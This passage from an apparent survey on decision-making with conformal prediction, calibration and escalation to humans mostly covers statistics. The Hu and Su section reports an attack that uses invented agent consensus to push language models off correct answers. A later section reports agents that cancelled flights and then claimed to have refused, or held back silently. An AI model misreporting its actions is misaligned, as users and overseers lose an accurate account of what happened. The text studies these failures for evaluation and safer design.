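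The drop in coverage caused by a distribution shift is hard to predict. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, studied eight supply-chain prediction tasks during the COVID-19 pandemic. Lee trained the models on data from before February 2020, calibrated them on the following months, and tested them on later ones. Coverage fell by 0.1 percentage points on one task and by 77.1 on another. Standard tests for distribution shift detected a change in all eight tasks, but the test statistics had almost no relation to how much coverage fell.

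Heavy reliance on a single input was a better warning sign. Across 16 tasks, the degree of reliance had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the fall in coverage, although two of the eight supply-chain models avoided the most severe falls despite giving one input over 40% of the weight in their predictions. The sign worked for gradient-boosted trees, a common method for tabular data, but much less well for random forests and neural networks. In a single run, retraining recovered only about 19 points of coverage.

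### Language models that see each other's answers

Exchangeability can fail even when the questions stay the same. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, calibrated language models on multiple-choice questions that each model answered alone. They then showed the models the same questions with an invented conversation in which other agents all gave the same wrong answer.

Many models moved probability away from the correct answer, which then dropped out of the set. Coverage fell to 73.9% with four small open models and a 90% target, and to 69.8% with six models and seven types of task. It rose above 90% when the invented agents disagreed with each other or were all correct. The largest model, Qwen2.5-32B, had only 63% coverage, so greater size did not prevent the drop here. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may react differently.

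An operator who watches only overall coverage could easily mistake a targeted attack for a minor lapse. Hu and Su simulated an attacker who doesn't know the correct answers and puts pressure only on the 10% of questions where the models are least confident. Coverage on those questions fell from 92% to 52%, while overall coverage fell only from 90.1% to 86.0%.

A standard correction for changed inputs gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new ones. It has no effect here because the questions are identical, so every weight is 1. Counting the conversation as part of the input doesn't help, because the attacker can rewrite it at any time, which leaves no stable distribution to estimate. Calibrating each model separately also left three of the four models between 61% and 74%.

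Calibrating on answers that the models gave under the same pressure restored 90% coverage, but the average set grew from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options. A system that acts alone only when the set has one member went from handling 44.6% of questions without a human to 3.6%. Calibrating this way would also require the operator to know in advance which questions an attacker will target. Calculating each set before a model sees the other agents' answers would avoid the problem, but the set would then not reflect anything the agents learn from one another.

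## When would probabilities serve better than a set?

Most of the methods so far start from a model that gives a probability for every diagnosis, but the doctor sees only a list. Two patients in the first section had the same set but opposite odds. A doctor who knew the odds would have an expected loss of 0.7, while a doctor who saw only the set and used maximin would test both patients, with an average expected loss of 2.5. However, the odds are useful only if the doctor can trust them.

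### What calibrated forecasts guarantee

A forecast here means the full list of probabilities for one patient. Forecasts are calibrated if, among all patients with the same forecast, the share with each diagnosis equals its forecast probability. Of 100 patients with a forecast of 70% pneumonia and 30% COVID-19, about 70 should have pneumonia.

With calibrated forecasts, best response has the lowest expected loss of any policy that uses the forecasts alone. To see why, group the patients by forecast. Within a group with forecast q, the average loss from action a is

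Σ q(y) ℓ(a, y),

because the diagnoses occur with frequencies q. Best response picks the action that makes this sum smallest. Any other policy that uses only the forecast must treat the whole group alike (or randomise), so it can't do better in any group, or on average.

The doctor also learns the average loss in advance, which helps when nobody follows up on the patients. But calibrated forecasts can still be inaccurate. Simeone gives the example of a model that ignores the observation and always reports the overall frequencies. Its forecasts are calibrated, but a doctor who best-responds to them gives every patient the same treatment.

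The main obstacle is the amount of data required. If a model rounds its probabilities to the nearest tenth, it can make 286 different forecasts for four diagnoses and 92,378 for ten. A hospital would need enough patients with each forecast to check it. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021) note in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* that the data requirement grows exponentially with the number of classes.

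### Calibration for the decisions at hand

Zhao and colleagues propose a weaker condition, decision calibration, which concerns only errors that matter to a chosen class of decision makers, each described by a loss table. For every table in the class, the average loss predicted from the forecasts must equal the average actual loss, whether actions are chosen by the best-response rule for that table or for any other table in the class with the same actions.

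Let δ be the best-response rule for the hospital's own table, and δ′ the rule for another table in the class. Using the hospital's losses throughout,

actual loss of δ = predicted loss of δ ≤ predicted loss of δ′ = actual loss of δ′.

The two equalities hold by decision calibration, and the inequality holds because δ minimises the predicted loss. So the hospital can't do better by acting as if it had one of the other tables.

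Common forms of calibration are special cases of decision calibration. For example, many developers check only that the top diagnosis's probability matches how often it is right. Zhao and colleagues prove that this is decision calibration for agents who either name a label or say "I don't know", with the same loss for every wrong label. This check isn't enough for the X-ray table, where some errors are much worse than others.

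For a single table, the hospital can group patients by their best-response action. In each of the four groups, the average forecast for each diagnosis should match how often that diagnosis occurs. The hospital then has to check only 12 numbers (three per group, since the fourth follows from the other three) instead of hundreds.

This check can miss errors within a group. Suppose best response sends 400 patients home. The forecast probability of Normal is 0.9 for 300 of them and 0.6 for the other 100, with the remaining probability on pneumonia. The forecasts imply 330 healthy patients, and 330 are healthy. But all of the first 300 might be healthy and only 30 of the other 100. Giving those 100 patients antibiotics would then reduce their total loss from 700 to 240.

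The doctor doesn't know that the errors follow this pattern, but *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues, 2025) proves that best response is still the minimax choice. Decision calibration allows for every forecast being exactly right, and in that case no policy beats best response. Best response has the same average loss in every other case that decision calibration allows, because the four group averages determine it, so no policy can have a lower worst-case expected loss. With weaker calibration, the optimal rule is a best response to a more pessimistic forecast, and with no calibration at all it is maximin over all outcomes, whatever the forecast.

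Zhao and colleagues also give a method for adjusting a model's forecasts until they are decision calibrated for every table with a limited number of actions. The method improved decisions on skin-lesion and ImageNet photographs, and the data it needs grow only polynomially with the numbers of actions and classes. However, *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that decision calibration is computationally inefficient even with two actions. This difficulty comes from covering so many tables at once, so a hospital with one fixed table can still check its group averages easily.

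### Coverage and the doctor's goals

Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, argue that coverage has no clear relation to what a decision maker wants. An agent who wants a low expected loss can choose an action directly from calibrated probabilities, but not from a prediction set, because the set doesn't show which of its members are more credible. Hullman and colleagues list several ways to use a set and conclude that no single one is best for such an agent.

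In the X-ray example, three of these ways lead to three different treatments for a patient with the set {Normal, Pneumonia}:

- One doctor knows that 60% of all patients are healthy, 20% have pneumonia and 10% have each of the other diseases. This doctor gives 95% of the probability to the set and divides it in proportion to those frequencies. Doing nothing then has the lowest expected loss, 2.85.
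- Another doctor divides the probability equally between the two members and gives antibiotics.
- A third assumes the worst case in the set and orders a test.

A doctor who knew how often each diagnosis occurs among patients with this set would do better than all three, but by using those frequencies rather than the coverage level. Hullman and colleagues add that a set gives no new information to someone who already knows how the images relate to the diagnoses.

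Some agents want a limit on their loss rather than a low expected loss. A doctor who wants a limit that holds for nine patients in ten can use maximin on a 90% set, and Hullman and colleagues accept that this may be reasonable in medicine. Accurate probabilities would serve this doctor too, since she could work out each action's 90% limit from them. But the set's guarantee needs far less data and holds even when the model is poor.

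A forecast calibrated on images may also be wrong when the doctor knows something the model doesn't, such as that the patient has lost their sense of smell, but the doctor can update it. If the forecast is 70% pneumonia and 30% COVID-19, and loss of smell is four times as common with COVID-19 as with pneumonia among patients with similar images, Bayes' rule changes the probabilities to about 37% and 63%. The best action then changes from antibiotics to testing. With only the set, the doctor would have no starting probabilities to update.

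### Using a set of probabilities

A credal set falls between a single forecast and a bare list of outcomes, and it can allow for the limited data behind a forecast. Suppose the hospital has 100 fresh labelled cases whose prediction set is {Normal, Pneumonia}, and 70 of them have pneumonia. The estimated expected loss is 2.4 for antibiotics and 3.9 for testing. Simeone points out that with a large sample, such an estimate for a fixed action is too low about half the time.

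A safer method is to consider every distribution within a distance r of the observed frequencies, where distance means the amount of probability that would have to move. With k outcomes and n cases, the choice

r = √((k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

ensures that the credal set contains the true distribution with probability at least 1 − δ. For four diagnoses, 100 cases and δ = 0.05, r is 0.17. Moving that much probability from Pneumonia to Normal raises the expected loss to 3.76 for antibiotics and 4.41 for testing. Γ-maximin still chooses antibiotics.

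If the credal set contains the true distribution, the true expected loss can't exceed the largest expected loss under any distribution in the set. The hospital can therefore say with 95% confidence that antibiotics have an average loss of at most 3.76 for such patients. With 1,000 cases and the same frequencies, this limit falls to 2.83.

### Conditional value at risk

If an agent cares how large losses are beyond the value at risk, it can use conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss in the worst fraction τ of cases.

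Suppose a patient is healthy with probability 0.95 and has pneumonia with probability 0.05, and take the harsher table, where untreated pneumonia has a loss of 100. With τ = 0.1, the worst tenth of cases for doing nothing is half pneumonia patients and half healthy ones, so the CVaR is 50. The CVaR for testing is 6, so an agent who minimises CVaR orders the test. An agent who minimises expected loss sends the patient home, because the expected loss is 5 for doing nothing and 5.85 for testing. An agent who uses value at risk also sends the patient home, because the 90% limit for doing nothing is 0.

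CVaR is also a worst-case expected loss. If P is the original distribution, it equals the largest expected loss over all distributions Q with

Q(y) ≤ P(y) / τ for every outcome y.

In the example, the probability of pneumonia can rise from 0.05 to at most 0.5, which again gives 0.5 × 100 = 50. Minimising CVaR is therefore Γ-maximin with a credal set built around P. But if P wrongly gives an outcome zero probability, every Q in the set does too, so CVaR offers no protection against that outcome.

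### Tail losses when the probabilities are uncertain

Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, address this problem by using a credal set in place of P. Their rule depends on another way to write CVaR:

CVaR = min over v of { v + E[max(loss − v, 0)] / τ }.

The rule uses the same threshold v for every patient and counts only the part of a loss above v. For each patient, it picks the action whose expected excess over v is smallest in the worst case over the credal set. To choose v, the agent applies the rule to held-out cases with many candidate thresholds and keeps the one with the lowest v + (average excess)/τ.

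Suppose a patient is either healthy or has pneumonia, and the credal set puts the probability of pneumonia between 0 and 0.2. With the original table and v = 0, the worst expected excess is 2 for doing nothing and 6 for testing, so the patient goes home without a test. With v = 5.5, the worst expected excess is 0.9 for doing nothing and 0.5 for testing, so the patient has a test. The two actions tie at v = 5.

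The rule includes several earlier ones as special cases.

| Credal set | Tail share τ | Resulting rule |
|---|---|---|
| One distribution | 1 | Best response |
| One distribution | Below 1 | Lowest CVaR under that distribution |
| Several distributions | 1 | Γ-maximin, also called robust Bayes |
| Several distributions | Near 0 | Wald's minimax over outcomes that the credal set allows |
| All distributions | Any | Wald's minimax over all outcomes |

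Löhr and colleagues build the credal set for a new image by comparing the image with training images, using the features a neural network has learned. The range of probabilities is narrow if many similar images have known labels and wide if few do. In one test, they trained a network on blood-cell images and then gave it breast scans. Their method assigned higher uncertainty to a randomly chosen breast scan than to a randomly chosen blood-cell image 98% of the time. Six other credal methods each did so less than 10% of the time.

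One test of the decision rule used simulated patients who were healthy or had flu or sepsis. The agent could send a patient home, treat them for flu or admit them to intensive care. Sending home a patient with sepsis had a loss of 20, and admitting a healthy patient had a loss of 8. One group of sepsis patients had unusual features, and the training data included only about 6 of the 120 who would normally have appeared.

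Compared with best response, the new rule reduced the CVaR from 10.2 to 6.7 and raised the average loss from 1.63 to 1.97. Admitting everyone would have given a CVaR of 8 and an average loss of about 5.8, so the rule did more than add blanket caution. With a single estimated distribution or a credal set from ten networks, the same rule admitted nearly everyone.

The advantage depended on the missing data. With 30 unusual sepsis patients in training, the CVaR was 7.4 for best response, 6.49 for the new method and 6.36 for the version with ten networks. The new method would still take less compute, since it trains only one network.

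In a simulated driving task, a short route had a 27% chance of a crash, and a long detour was safe. An agent that minimised CVaR with estimated probabilities took the short route as long as it had seen no crash there, because it estimated the risk as zero. The credal agent still allowed a crash probability of up to 0.21 per hazardous square after eight safe observations, and it never crashed. But the short route averaged a reward of 20.4, compared with 14 for the detour. The detour is better only for an agent that gives bad outcomes more weight than the average reward does.

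Löhr and colleagues leave open whether their credal sets can have a guarantee like that of conformal prediction.

### Using every conformal level

Conformal prediction can itself supply a credal set if the agent uses the sets for all levels instead of choosing one. As the first section explained, each diagnosis has a plausibility, the highest miss rate up to which it stays in the set, and the agent can raise the largest plausibility to 1. Write π(y) for the plausibility of diagnosis y. Martin, Prim and Williams (2026), in *Decision-making with possibilistic inferential models*, score an action by its upper expected loss, which is its worst loss averaged over all levels:

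U(a) = ∫₀¹ max{ℓ(a, y) : π(y) > s} ds.

This equals the largest expected loss over the corresponding credal set. They choose the action with the smallest U(a) because, they argue, the agent has no reason to consider one distribution in the set more likely than another.

Suppose the plausibility is 1 for Pneumonia, 0.4 for COVID-19 and 0.1 for Normal, and other evidence has ruled out lung opacity. The set has three members for levels s below 0.1, two for levels from 0.1 to 0.4, and one for levels above 0.4. The weights in the table are the lengths of these ranges.

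| Action | Worst loss, all three (weight 0.1) | Worst loss, {Pneumonia, COVID-19} (weight 0.3) | Loss, {Pneumonia} (weight 0.6) | Upper expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Antibiotics | 8 | 7 | 0 | 2.9 |
| Quarantine | 8 | 7 | 7 | 7.1 |
| Testing | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3.3 |

The doctor gives antibiotics. Maximin with the 90% set, {Pneumonia, COVID-19}, would select testing, because it doesn't use the fact that pneumonia stays in the set at much stricter levels. With the harsher table, giving antibiotics to a COVID-19 patient has a loss of 70, which raises the upper expected loss of antibiotics to 28, so the doctor orders a test.

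The guarantee is that, for any α, the chance that the actual loss exceeds U(a)/α for even one action is at most α. To prove it, let y be the true diagnosis. At every level s below π(y), the set contains y, so the worst loss in the set is at least ℓ(a, y). These levels have total length π(y), and losses are never negative, so

U(a) ≥ π(y) ℓ(a, y) for every action a.

If ℓ(a, y) is greater than U(a)/α for some action a, then π(y) is less than α. The conformal set at level 1 − α then misses the true diagnosis y, which happens with probability at most α. Martin and colleagues prove this for unknown parameters of a statistical model, but the argument requires only coverage at every level, which conformal prediction provides.

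The result covers all actions at once, so it still holds when the doctor chooses the action after seeing the plausibilities. But the bound is weak. For antibiotics and α = 0.1, it limits the loss to 29, although no loss in the original table is above 10 and the ordinary 90% set gives a limit of 7 for the same action. The coverage is still marginal, so U(a) may be too low for particular kinds of patient. The upper expected loss is therefore more useful for ranking actions than for bounding the loss.

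*Decision theory via model-free generalized fiducial inference* (Williams and Liu, 2024) develops a related score for continuous outcomes. In the simplest version, n past observations divide the possible range into n + 1 intervals, and the next observation is equally likely to fall in any of them. An action's score is its worst loss in each interval, averaged over the intervals.

For example, suppose a hospital used 2, 4, 5 and 9 thousand litres of oxygen on four days, and daily use is always between 0 and 12 thousand. The loss is the difference between the amount ordered and the amount used. For an order of 5 thousand, the worst losses in the five intervals are 5, 3, 1, 4 and 7 thousand, and the score is their average, 4 thousand. The average loss on the four past days would have been only 2 thousand.

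Williams and Liu prove that the score approaches the true expected loss as data accumulate, if outcomes are bounded and the loss is a convex function of the outcome. They leave guarantees for small samples to later work.

### What each input requires

| Input | What the agent must assume | Cost | Suitable goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated probabilities | Forecasts match frequencies, at least within each recommended action | Many cases for full calibration, fewer for decision calibration | Low expected loss |
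| Prediction set | Calibration cases and new cases are exchangeable | A few dozen cases, but no odds within the set | A loss limit that holds for most cases |
| Credal set | The set contains the true distribution | Enough similar cases to narrow the set, and more computation | Low expected or tail loss despite uncertain probabilities |

A hospital can use probabilities for some treatments and a credal set for others. With 1,000 labelled X-rays, it might find that best response sends 400 patients home and quarantines 20. Among the 400, the frequency of illness would have a standard error of at most 2.5 percentage points, precise enough for a useful check on the forecasts. Among the 20, the standard error for the frequency of COVID-19 could be as high as 11 points. The doctor could use best response to decide whom to send home and a credal set to decide whom to quarantine.

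## When should the agent abstain or pass the case to a human?

A program that reads X-rays can abstain, meaning it declines to choose a treatment, or escalate, meaning it passes the case to a human or a stronger system. Simeone treats both as additional actions that the agent compares with the rest. One can give abstention a fixed loss, or give an escalated case the loss of the human's final decision.

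### What the rules for sets imply

Suppose an agent must either name the true label or abstain. A right answer has a loss of 0, a wrong one has a loss of 1, and abstaining has a loss of c, between 0 and 1. The prediction set has k ≥ 2 labels, and the agent uses the confined reading, which assumes the true label is certain to be in the set.

- Under maximin, the agent abstains for every c below 1. Any label it names could be wrong, so each has a worst loss of 1, while abstention never costs more than c.
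- Abstention is E-admissible only if c is at most 1 − 1/k. The best guess has an expected loss of 1 minus the largest probability, and the largest of k probabilities is at least 1/k. The expected loss of the best guess is therefore at most 1 − 1/k, which it reaches when all k labels are equally likely.
- Interval dominance never rules abstention out. To do so, some label would need a worst loss below c, and every label has a worst loss of 1. Maximality never rules it out either, because no label is right under every member of the set.

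The E-admissibility limit is 0.5 for two labels, 0.75 for four and 0.9 for ten. With two labels and c = 0.8, a maximin agent abstains, although choosing a label by coin toss would give it an expected loss of 0.5 whichever label is true. If the agent may randomise and scores a lottery by its expected loss, a maximin agent also abstains only when c is below 1 − 1/k.

If the set has one label, that label is certainly right under the confined reading, so the agent never abstains. Under the coverage reading, the label may be wrong with probability α, so a Γ-maximin agent abstains if the loss from abstaining, c, is below α. At 90% coverage, it abstains only if that loss is less than a tenth of the loss from an error.

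### Chow's rule

An agent with probabilities can use a simpler test. The most likely label has an expected loss equal to its probability of error, so the agent should abstain if that probability exceeds c, the loss from abstaining. C. K. Chow studied this test in work published in 1970. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) cites Chow's work as an early example of selective prediction, in which a model may decline to answer.

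Suppose two patients have the same set {Pneumonia, COVID-19}, but the probability of pneumonia is 0.9 for the first and 0.5 for the second. If c is 0.3, Chow's rule names pneumonia for the first patient, where the probability of error is 0.1, and abstains for the second, where it is 0.5. Maximin abstains for both. E-admissibility permits abstention for both, because it requires only that Chow's rule would abstain (or be indifferent) under some distribution on the set.

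A prediction set with only one label can also have a high probability of error. In the first section's example, a hospital that asked for 85% coverage gave one patient the set {Pneumonia}, although the model's probability of pneumonia was 0.55. An agent that acts on every single-label set would decide this case itself. Chow's rule with c = 0.3 would abstain, because the probability of error is 0.45, which is greater than c.

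Chow's rule depends on good probabilities, and with an overconfident model it abstains too rarely.

### Why the number of labels is a poor trigger

Many systems escalate whenever the set has more than one member. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, built such a system for robots that follow spoken or written instructions. Two of their examples show the weakness of this rule, which treats them the same because each set has two members. If someone asks for a soda and there is a Coke and a Sprite on the table, either drink will do, so a question wastes the person's time. If someone asks the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave and one of two bowls is metal, the wrong choice could start a fire.

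Ren and colleagues extend their method to the soda case by requiring only that the set contain at least one acceptable plan. This allows smaller sets, but a set with both drinks would still trigger a question.

A better trigger for escalation is the worst-case loss of the agent's best action, as the X-ray table shows. Suppose escalation has a loss of 4 for every patient. For {Pneumonia, COVID-19, Lung Opacity}, testing has a worst-case loss of 3, so a maximin agent orders the test without escalating. The labels in {Normal, Pneumonia} call for very different treatments, so every other action has a worst-case loss of at least 6 and the agent escalates, even though this set is smaller.

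E-admissibility gives the same result in a similar comparison of two-member sets. Escalation is E-admissible for {Normal, Pneumonia} if its loss is at most 4.44, but for {Pneumonia, COVID-19} only if its loss is at most about 2.63. Each limit is the highest expected loss that the best ordinary action can have, so these limits generalise the 1 − 1/k limit to any loss table.

Even a set with one member can justify escalation. With the harsher table and 90% coverage, the best action other than escalation for a patient with the set {Normal} was testing, which had a worst-case expected loss of 6, so escalating at a loss of 4 is better.

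### What an empty set means

A conformal set can also be empty. At 85% coverage, the hospital's probability threshold for including a diagnosis was 0.34, so a patient whose possible diagnoses had probabilities of 0.32, 0.28, 0.22 and 0.18 would get an empty set.

An empty set always misses the patient's diagnosis. These misses count towards α, so the share of empty sets can't exceed α on average. The set is empty here only because no diagnosis stands out, though some authors treat an empty set as a sign of an unusual case. The same probabilities would give a set of three diagnoses at 90% coverage, where the threshold was 0.22.

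Maximin can't choose an action from an empty set, because there is no worst member to consider. The agent can escalate, or it can replace the empty set with the full list, which never lowers coverage. It should not take an empty set of diagnoses to mean that the patient has no disease.

Empty sets also make it harder to control experts' workload by adjusting α, the permitted miss rate. Haas and Hüllermeier (2024), in *Conformalized prescriptive machine learning for uncertainty-aware automated decision making*, suggest raising α when experts are scarce, so that the sets shrink and the system decides more cases. In their experiments, the system decided the most cases at intermediate values of α. When α was 0.03 or less, every set had several members and the system decided no cases. When α was very high, the system often abstained because many sets were empty.

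### The cost of asking a human

Suppose again that a wrong label has a loss of 1. Let e_M be the machine's error rate on the cases it would escalate, e_H the human's error rate on those same cases, r the cost of a review and d the cost of the delay. Escalation lowers the total loss if

e_H + r + d < e_M.

The agent should use the human's error rate on the cases it passes on, rather than the average over all cases, because it passes on the difficult ones. For example, blurred images that are hard for the model to classify may also be hard for a radiologist.

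For example, a hospital has 1,000 X-rays to read, and its program would escalate 200 of them to a radiologist. The program would misread 80 of those 200, and the radiologist would misread 30. Each misreading counts as a loss of 1, and the review and the resulting delay each add 0.05 per escalated X-ray. Escalation then has a total loss of 30 + 200 × 0.10 = 50, compared with 80 if the program decides alone.

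Now suppose the radiologist misreads 66 of the 200 escalated images. Escalation then has a total loss of 86, which is worse than letting the program decide, even though the radiologist is still more accurate than the program on these images. If the radiologist misreads only 14 of the other 800, the overall error rate is 8%. A manager who applied that rate to the escalated images would expect 16 errors and a total loss of 36.

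Escalating too many cases can also be worse than escalating none. In the example with the first radiologist, suppose the program sends 200 more X-rays, of which it would misread 20 and the radiologist would misread 10. If the longer queue raises the loss from delay from 0.05 to 0.15 for every escalated X-ray, escalating all 400 gives a total loss of 40 + 400 × 0.20 = 120. The total loss is 100 if the program escalates none and 70 if it escalates only the original 200.

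Delays grow quickly near full capacity. In the simplest queueing model, cases arrive at random and one person reviews them at an average rate. The average time from arrival to result, in hours, is

1 / (capacity per hour − arrivals per hour).

If the hospital can review ten cases an hour, a patient waits 12 minutes on average when five cases arrive each hour, one hour when nine arrive, and two hours when 9.5 arrive. At nine an hour, each further case adds about ten hours to the total waiting time because it also delays other patients. A fixed value of c doesn't account for this added delay. The agent should escalate less readily as the queue grows, or the hospital should hire another reader.

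### Robots that ask for help

In Ren and colleagues' system, a language model proposes four possible next steps, and the program adds "an option not listed here". The model gives each option a probability, and a conformal threshold based on about 400 labelled scenarios determines which options stay in the set. The robot acts if one option remains and otherwise asks a person to choose. For multi-step tasks, the calibration uses the model's least confident correct step, so the guarantee covers the whole task.

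A kitchen robot with a target of choosing the right plan in 85% of trials did so in 87%, asking for help in 67%. Without help, its first choice was right in only 62%. If the trials were comparable, about 25 of every 67 requests for help changed the outcome. In most of the others, the robot's first choice was already acceptable. The robot completed only 76% of tasks because the guarantee covers the choice of plan but not whether the robot grips objects successfully.

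The guarantee also assumes that the person always answers correctly. If one answer in ten were wrong, the share of correct plans could fall by up to 6.7 points, to about 80%. Ren and colleagues don't report an error rate for the trials in which the robot acted alone. Those made up 33% of trials, and 13% of all plans were wrong, so the rate could be anywhere between 0 and 39%.

### Language models that decline to answer

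An open-ended question has no short list of labels, so *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) measures confidence by the agreement between answers. A Gemini Pro model gave one main answer and ten more varied ones, then judged how many of the ten matched the main answer. The system abstained if the number of matches fell below a threshold set by conformal risk control.

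On questions about people's daily schedules, with a 10% target and 3,200 calibration questions, the system abstained on 11.7% and answered 8.2% incorrectly, or 9.3% of the questions it answered. The true error rates may be higher because a language model also graded the answers, and according to the researchers' calibration, its grading could understate the error rate by up to five points. The method also can't detect a wrong answer that the model repeats every time.

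The 10% limit applies to the chance that the system both answers and is wrong. A system that abstains on 80% of questions and gets half of its answers wrong would meet it. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) instead aims to control the probability that an answer is correct, given that the model answers, which is more useful to someone who has received an answer.

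### Debating models that refer their disagreements

Several models can debate a question and still agree on a wrong answer. In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) had three language models discuss multiple-choice questions over four rounds and give a probability for every option. The researchers averaged these probabilities and used split conformal prediction to produce a set of answers. The system acts if the set contains one answer, passes the case to a human if it contains more than one, and treats an empty set as an anomaly that needs full review.

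With a 95% target, coverage in the last round was 94.5% on mathematics and 96.4% on law, but the system settled 98.2% of the mathematics questions by itself and only 6.2% of the law questions. Among answers it settled before the last round, 5.4% were wrong in mathematics and 10.0% in law, though the law figure is based on about 30 questions. The coverage guarantee doesn't extend to these early answers, because it applies only to a round fixed in advance and the system stopped as soon as the set had one member.

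Across eight subjects, the models ended up agreeing unanimously on 586 wrong answers and 3,434 right ones. The final sets had more than one member for 81.9% of the wrong answers and 31.9% of the right ones. If all the questions with these larger sets went to a reviewer, the reviewer would receive about 1,575, and the models would be wrong on about 30% of them. Escalation would help only if the reviewer's error rate on those questions were far enough below 30% to justify the review and delay. No human reviewed them in the experiment, so whether escalation would help is unknown.

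On law questions, the trigger was almost useless for choosing which ones to send to a human. It flagged 97.5% of the unanimous wrong answers, but also 95.9% of the unanimous right ones. About 32% of the flagged answers were wrong, the same share as among all unanimous law answers.

A simple threshold did almost as well as the conformal rule over the eight subjects. Escalating whenever the top probability was below 0.95 sent 79.4% of the wrong answers and 26.8% of the right ones to a human. The conformal rule caught about 15 more errors than the threshold by sending about 190 more questions. Even with a perfect reviewer, those extra reviews are worthwhile only if the loss from a review is less than about 8% of the loss from an error.

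The similarity is unsurprising because the two triggers can coincide. In mathematics with a 90% target, an option needed a probability of at least 0.874 to enter the final set, so no set could contain two options. The system acted exactly when the top probability reached 0.874, which is Chow's rule with c = 0.126. In law with a 95% target, an option needed only 0.003, so an answer with a probability of 0.99 would go to a human if the runner-up had the other 0.01. In both subjects, the threshold came from the coverage target, and nobody weighed the burden of a review against the harm of an error. Conformal prediction adds the coverage guarantee and a shortlist for the reviewer.

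### Goodwill claims at a car maker

Haas and Hüllermeier studied a business where human review already existed. When a car breaks down after its warranty has expired, BMW may pay part or all of the repair bill as goodwill. Experts choose the percentage separately for labour and parts. The researchers trained a model on 15,397 past requests to predict no payment, partial payment or full payment, and then the percentage for partial payments. The system decides a request itself only if the prediction set, and for partial payments the prediction interval, is small enough.

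When the system decided every claim automatically, it was about 92% accurate for labour and 90% for parts. When it decided about 70% of claims and sent the rest to experts, accuracy on the automatic decisions rose to 98% for both. For labour, the model's prediction differed from the expert's decision on roughly one in five of the claims sent to experts.

Haas and Hüllermeier don't offer a guarantee. They tried 1,000 random settings on the test claims and reported the best trade-offs on those same claims, so results on new claims may be slightly worse. They also measure accuracy as agreement with past experts. They suspect that experts often chose 50% as a default, and a model that repeats this habit is counted as correct. Every escalated claim is also counted as correct, because the expert's decision is the standard, so the data can't show whether experts do better than the model on difficult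 claims.

| System | Target | Result | Escalated or undecided | Error among automatic decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen robot | 85% right plans | 87% | 67% | Not reported, at most 39% |
| Language model, schedule questions | At most 10% answered wrongly | 8.2% | 11.7% | 9.3% |
| Debating models, mathematics | 95% coverage | 94.5% | 1.8% | 5.4% |
| Debating models, law | 95% coverage | 96.4% | 93.8% | 10.0% |
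| Goodwill claims, labour | None | – | 31% | 2.2% |
| Goodwill claims, parts | None | – | 29% | 1.9% |

The law and mathematics rows show that coverage is a poor guide to the other two columns. As with any action, errors can concentrate among the cases the system decides alone, especially when it decides few cases that way.

### Agents that act when they should stop

The systems above have a separate rule for stopping. Many agents built on language models have no such rule and rely on the model's own judgement. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. The agent should act in one task of each pair. In the other, a single change, such as a missing detail or a conflicting record, makes acting wrong. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pair fully right. One that ignores the content and acts with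 probability p gets a share p(1 − p) of pairs fully right, which is at most 25%.

The best model got 59.5% of pairs right. On average, models handled 80.6% of the tasks that called for action and 59.1% of those that called for stopping. They were no more careful when an action would change something, stopping correctly on 58.5% of those tasks and on 61.8% of tasks that only asked for information. Newer models may do better, but in this group a model that solved the first task of a pair was, if anything, slightly less likely to stop on the second.

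In 2.6% of the runs that called for stopping, the agent took the action and then claimed to have refused. This is rare but dangerous, because the user believes nothing has happened. Seven models cancelled a user's flight before correctly pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other, which left the user without a seat. In another 17.8% of runs, the agent held back without telling the user that there was a problem.

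In 74% of the failures that arose during a task, the agent had already seen the reason to stop in a tool's output but carried on, so more information would not have prevented them.

Models that plan for robots have a similar tendency. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel et al., 2026) paired 1,250 images with 6,069 instructions that a robot should not carry out as given. Some referred to absent objects, and others were impossible or ambiguous. The best model abstained on 39.0% of the instructions, and a model made for robots abstained on 16.5%. When an instruction could refer to several objects, the six models abstained only 2.6% of the time on average and usually picked one object. Some of these choices may be harmless, as with the two sodas. If a person says "move the wooden block" and there are several, perhaps any block will do.

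Adding an explicit policy and examples to the prompt raised the robot model's abstention rate from 18.2% to 93.6% on a subset of 1,000 instructions. But every instruction in this test calls for abstention, so a robot that refused everything would score 100%. The result doesn't show whether the new prompt also makes the robot refuse reasonable requests. Testing the prompt on the paired tasks that Liu and colleagues used would show this.

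### When is escalation safe?

Escalation is safe only if nothing bad happens while the case waits. A goodwill claim can wait a day, but a patient with sepsis may die in that time, and a car that stops on a motorway may cause a crash. For such cases, the agent needs a safe temporary action, and the loss assigned to escalation should include the harm from that action. For example, a hospital might start antibiotics at once and have a doctor review them within the hour.

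The human must also do better than the machine on the cases the agent escalates, by enough to justify the review and the delay. To check this, the hospital needs a diagnosis that depends on neither, such as a later laboratory result. It can compare their errors on a sample of escalated cases and repeat the comparison whenever the threshold changes, because the agent will then escalate different cases. If the human is no better, more data or another test may help more than a second opinion.

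Finally, the agent has to halt before the harm occurs. Lin and colleagues argue that a confidence score at the final step comes too late for an agent that works in stages. Each stage needs a check on whether intervening then would change the outcome. A travel agent should therefore find and hold a new seat before it cancels the old one. The surrounding software can enforce this without relying on the model's judgement. Liu and colleagues describe a proposal by Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian for a checkpoint that blocks a tool call when the agent lacks a needed detail, a verification or the authority to act. The checkpoint would block the cancellation until someone had resolved the problem, whatever the model told the user.

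## Do people decide better when shown prediction sets?

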